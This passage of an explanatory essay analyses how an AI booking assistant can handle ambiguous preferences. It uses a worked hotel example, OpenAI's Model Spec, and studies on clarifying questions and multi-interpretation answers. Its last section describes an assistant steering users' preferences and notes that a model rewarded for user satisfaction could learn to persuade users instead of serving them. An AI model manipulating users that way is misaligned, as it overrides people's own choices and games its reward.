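| The user adds that they are on a budget and want to walk to the venue | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 | B | 0.09 |
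| The user mentioned light sleep only when apologising for a missed call | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | C | 0.25 |
| The user says that quiet is everything, but has always booked noisy, central hotels | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | B | 1.36 |

Asking is most useful when there is strong evidence for both extremes. In the third row, asking is worth a fair amount even though the assistant is 85 per cent sure of one reading, because hotel C would be a poor choice if that reading were wrong.

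All these figures are based on the assumption that a point is worth the same on every reading. That is hard to defend, since a person who lies awake all night may lose far more than a typical traveller gains from a shorter walk. Suppose someone who cares only about quiet would sleep badly even at B, so B scores 2 for them instead of 7. With the original probabilities, B still scores highest without asking, at 6.5, but asking is now worth up to 0.92.

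Asking is also more worthwhile for longer stays. If the scores are for one night, and answering a question bothers the user as much as losing one point for one night, then asking isn't worthwhile for a two-night stay, where it gains at most 0.84 points. It is just worthwhile for our user's three nights, where it could gain 1.26 points, and it is clearly worthwhile for someone moving to Lisbon for a month.

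### Acting without a question

The assistant can save the user's time by planning for the worst and booking hotel B without asking, since B does well on every reading. This also limits the user's regret, because B's score is at most 3 points below the best available, compared with 3.4 for A and 7 for C. But this approach depends on such a hotel existing. If B were full, A and C would be almost tied at 5.95 and 5.97, and a question would be worth up to 1 point.

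Alternatively, the assistant can offer three hotels that differ in how quiet they are. A user who chooses well among them gets an expected score of 7.42, the same as one who answers a perfect question, without having to describe their priorities in the abstract. If the hotels were equally quiet, the user's choice wouldn't show how much they would give up for quiet.

If the assistant has room for only two hotels, it should offer A and B, which together have an expected score of 7.30, compared with 7.12 for B and C and 6.97 for A and C. A belongs on the list because it is so much better than the others for the few users who want silence above all. An assistant that chose the two hotels with the highest individual expected scores would leave it out.

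The assistant can also book B and state its assumption: "I've assumed that price and distance still matter to you. There is a silent hotel, but it costs 40 euros more a night and is far from the venue." If half of the users who would prefer another hotel speak up, the expected score rises from 7.00 to 7.21. The assistant has to state the assumption specifically, because a user can't tell what to correct in "I've taken your preferences into account."

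| Approach | Expected score, ignoring the user's effort | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book B and say nothing | 7.00 | Nothing | Users who would prefer A or C don't find out |
| Book B and state the assumption | 7.21, if half of those who disagree speak up | Read two sentences | Busy users may not notice |
| Offer A and B | 7.30 | Make one comparison | Leaves out C |
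| Offer all three | 7.42 | Compare three hotels | Takes longest to read |
| Ask which reading is right | 7.42 | Describe their priorities before seeing any hotels | The answer may be unreliable |

For a request like this one, offering two or three hotels seems best if the user is there to choose. If they have stepped away and expect to come back to a finished booking, stating an assumption is better.

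### When the action cannot be undone

Stating an assumption after the booking helps only if the user can still change the booking. If hotel B gives no refunds, the expected score falls back to 7.00, and the assistant needs to state its assumption before it pays.

A refundable room lets the user switch hotels later, but it usually charges more. Suppose, as before, that 10 euros a night changes a hotel's price score by one point, and that B charges 10 euros extra for a refundable room. Price has an average weight of 0.27 across the three readings, so the extra charge lowers B's overall score by 0.27 points. If every user who preferred another hotel asked to switch, switching would add 0.42 points. The assistant should pay the extra only if it expects at least about two-thirds of those users to ask.

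When cancelling is free, the assistant can book B at once and ask its question afterwards, so the user doesn't lose the room while they think. But it can't take back an email to the landlord about noise, so it has more reason to check the wording with the user before sending it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, recommends a similar mixture of methods. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider "plausible implicit goals and preferences" as well as the literal wording of a request. When the user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When acting on the user's behalf, it should also keep the expected harm from irreversible mistakes low.

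In one example, a user planning a business trip to London has meetings near Canary Wharf, wants a hotel nearby, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. In the recommended reply, the assistant first sets out a plan and asks for corrections. It says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and it proposes a total budget of $4,000.

The user hadn't mentioned a budget, so the assistant proposes a figure that they can change instead of asking an open question about price. It evidently doesn't take their silence to mean that any price is acceptable. Changing a figure takes the user less effort than thinking of one, and the assistant gets all its assumptions approved in a single exchange. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything automatically.

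In another example, a user on ChatGPT's free plan is curious about upgrading. They mostly need quick coding hints and help with emails, and mention that "money is pretty tight this month". The recommended reply offers a comparison of both plans and suggests that the free one may be enough. OpenAI wrote this example to show that the model shouldn't push paid products, so it isn't direct guidance on passing remarks. It still fits the salient reading well, since the remark about money affects the advice without ruling out the paid plan. However, the user's modest needs already point to the free plan, so the example doesn't show what the model should do for a user who is short of money but would benefit greatly from the paid plan.

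OpenAI illustrates actions that are hard to undo with a user who wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Like the refundable room, archiving makes a wrong guess easy to correct.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

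The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. By his account, the model should now cover several interpretations of an ambiguous request where possible, and check with the user when they might not endorse the request on reflection. It should use what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. The new version also includes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

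OpenAI also moved its principle about controlling side effects from a level that users can't override to one they can. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but noted a view that it makes no practical difference. The change seems reasonable for a hotel booking, because a user who writes "just book something, don't check with me" has accepted the risk of a poor choice.

None of this shows how the models behave. OpenAI reports overall rates of compliance with the Spec, from its own tests, of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These tests cover everything from safety to tone, so a model could do well on them and still handle ambiguous requests badly.

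### Users who are not average

The October 2025 version also told the model to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid asking trivial questions. An obvious objection is that this assumption serves people with unusual goals or preferences badly.

Suppose 95 in 100 travellers have the default weights, 5 care only about quiet, and nobody has mentioned noise. Hotel C's expected score is 7.18, so an assistant that maximises the expected score will book C rather than B for all of them. The 95 gain 0.4 points each, and the other five lose 4 points each. This policy gives the highest average score, but it leaves the same five people worse off on every trip.

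An average may also match nobody's preferences. If half of all travellers care only about price and half only about distance, the average gives both equal weight. In our example, the average weight on quiet is 0.46, which isn't the weight under any of the three readings.

In OpenAI's defence, the average is only a starting point, which the model should abandon when instructions or context call for something else. Another argument against treating passing remarks as incidental is that users with unusual needs have the most reason to mention them, so an assistant that discounts these remarks will mostly harm the people its defaults already serve poorly.

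But mentioning a need can take more than the effort of typing. A traveller may not want to tell a booking assistant about a disability or an anxiety disorder, and may be tired of explaining it. Asking all 100 travellers about noise would help the five, but the other 95 would get an unnecessary question. It would be better for the assistant to tell everyone the main drawback of the hotel it has chosen, such as "It's on a lively street, so expect some noise at night." This takes one sentence, and a light sleeper can ask for another hotel without saying why.

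### Training models to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about whatever would improve the result most. They chose image generation because requests for pictures nearly always leave things out.

They began with detailed written descriptions of photographs and split each one into separate details. For each training example, they hid between 1 and 15 of these details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second language model played the user. It saw the full description but was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. At the end of the conversation, the assistant wrote a description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description contained.

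The assistant had 32 conversations about each training request, and the training method compared each conversation's reward with the average for that request. Details that the assistant could guess from the request alone tended to appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so they made little difference to how a conversation's reward compared with the average. The assistant therefore learned mainly from questions that uncovered something it couldn't have guessed.

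The researchers then tested the model on 78 new descriptions. The table shows the average share of hidden details in the final description when the simulated user answered every question.

| Number of questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One for each hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

The trained model was no better at guessing, so its improvement came from asking better questions. Its questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average, depending on the version and test, and drew longer answers, so the user had more to read and write.

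The trained models were worse at judging when to stop asking. When they could decide how many questions to ask, they asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the hidden details than when the number was fixed. Pranav M R and colleagues also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9 per cent of the details, slightly less than the 69.1 per cent for the version trained with patient users.

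The better questions also helped real users. In 456 sessions, 76 people tried to reproduce a picture they had seen, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they matched the picture significantly better while answering significantly fewer questions and spending less time.

Real requests differ from this task in two ways that matter for the hotel. The reward counted every hidden detail equally, and each was either present or absent, so the model never practised learning how much of one thing a person would give up for another. The participants also knew exactly what they were aiming for because the researchers had shown them the picture, whereas a traveller who has never compared hotels in Lisbon doesn't have such an exact goal.

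### Covering several readings in one reply

A model can also answer each plausible interpretation in a single reply. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to reply with up to five interpretations, each paired with an answer. For example, if someone searching a database types "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget," the model gives one answer that applies the budget to both kinds of film and another that applies it only to thrillers.

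For ambiguous questions, the model's reward was its recall, the share of valid answers that its reply covered. For questions with one valid answer, the reward was precision, the share of its answers that were right, so inventing alternatives lowered its reward. If all three hotels are valid answers to our user's request and the assistant offers only A and B, its recall is two-thirds. If the user had written "All I care about is quiet", only A would be right, and a reply offering all three would have a precision of one-third.

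This method needs less training data than one might expect. It requires several valid answers to each ambiguous question, which researchers can often get from cases where human annotators disagreed. Nobody has to write out the interpretations or any clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B Instruct on two collections of questions, one about passages of text (741 ambiguous and 5,727 unambiguous examples) and one about databases (1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 unambiguous). The ambiguous examples were harder for the model, so the researchers repeated them until they outnumbered the unambiguous ones three to one.

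The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the methods Saparina and Lapata compared it with. Human judges confirmed that its interpretations were meaningful and explained the answers. The ambiguous questions in the two collections averaged only about 2.2 or 2.3 valid answers each, and Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may be more suitable when a question has many more.

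The hotel request has few enough readings to list. But the reward treats every valid interpretation alike, so it doesn't train a model to put the most likely one first or give it more space. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants B, a reply that recommends B and mentions A in a sentence would serve them better than three paragraphs of equal weight.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

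The calculations above assume that the user already has a weight for quiet, which the assistant only has to discover. But some users form one only when they see the prices. A traveller asked "How much more would you pay for a silent hotel?" may make up a figure and ignore it ten minutes later.

In CoShop, a shopping benchmark from June 2026, users form preferences during the conversation, so an assistant can't learn them through questions alone. It would have to show users something to react to.

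Comparisons between real options suit this purpose better than questions about importance. The assistant might tell our user that A is silent but costs 40 euros a night more than B and is much farther from the venue. It might add that C is 10 euros cheaper than B and somewhat nearer, but noisy. If nearness and price count equally, someone who prefers B to A gives quiet a weight below 0.6, and someone who prefers B to C gives it a weight above about 0.27. The assistant can therefore book the right hotel after two easy choices, without asking the user for a number.

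The comparisons also help the user work out what they want. Someone who asked for quiet because of one bad night may realise they would gladly wear earplugs to save an hour's travel a day.

### Helping and steering

An assistant that helps people form preferences can also influence which ones they form. It might truthfully say either "Hotel C is a short walk from the venue and the cheapest of the three" or "Guests at hotel C complain about the noise." A traveller with no settled view might book C after reading the first and B after reading the second. Even a small change in how much they value quiet could change their choice.

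This influence is hard to detect afterwards, because the user will probably say that they got what they wanted, and by then it may be true. They could say so just as sincerely if the assistant had talked them into C.

Training can make this more or less likely. In the experiment by Pranav M R and colleagues, the target was a fixed description, so the model couldn't earn a higher reward by changing what the user wanted. But an assistant rewarded for the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation could score well either by finding the right hotel or by persuading the user to like the first one it found. The problem is worse with users like CoShop's, because there is no complete list of preferences from the start of the conversation to check the result against.

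An assistant that books B without comment still settles the trade-off between noise and price for the user, and gives them no chance to disagree. Under OpenAI's revised Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model can raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

When recommending a hotel, the assistant can describe each option by the same criteria, give the main drawback of the one it recommends, and include at least one it wouldn't have chosen. If it or its maker earns a commission, it should say so, and the user has good reason to discount its advice. The case for helping is strongest when the assistant has nothing to gain from the choice and the user can still cancel, and weakest when a company profits from one of the answers. OpenAI recognised this with the user who was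 short of money and wondering whether to upgrade.
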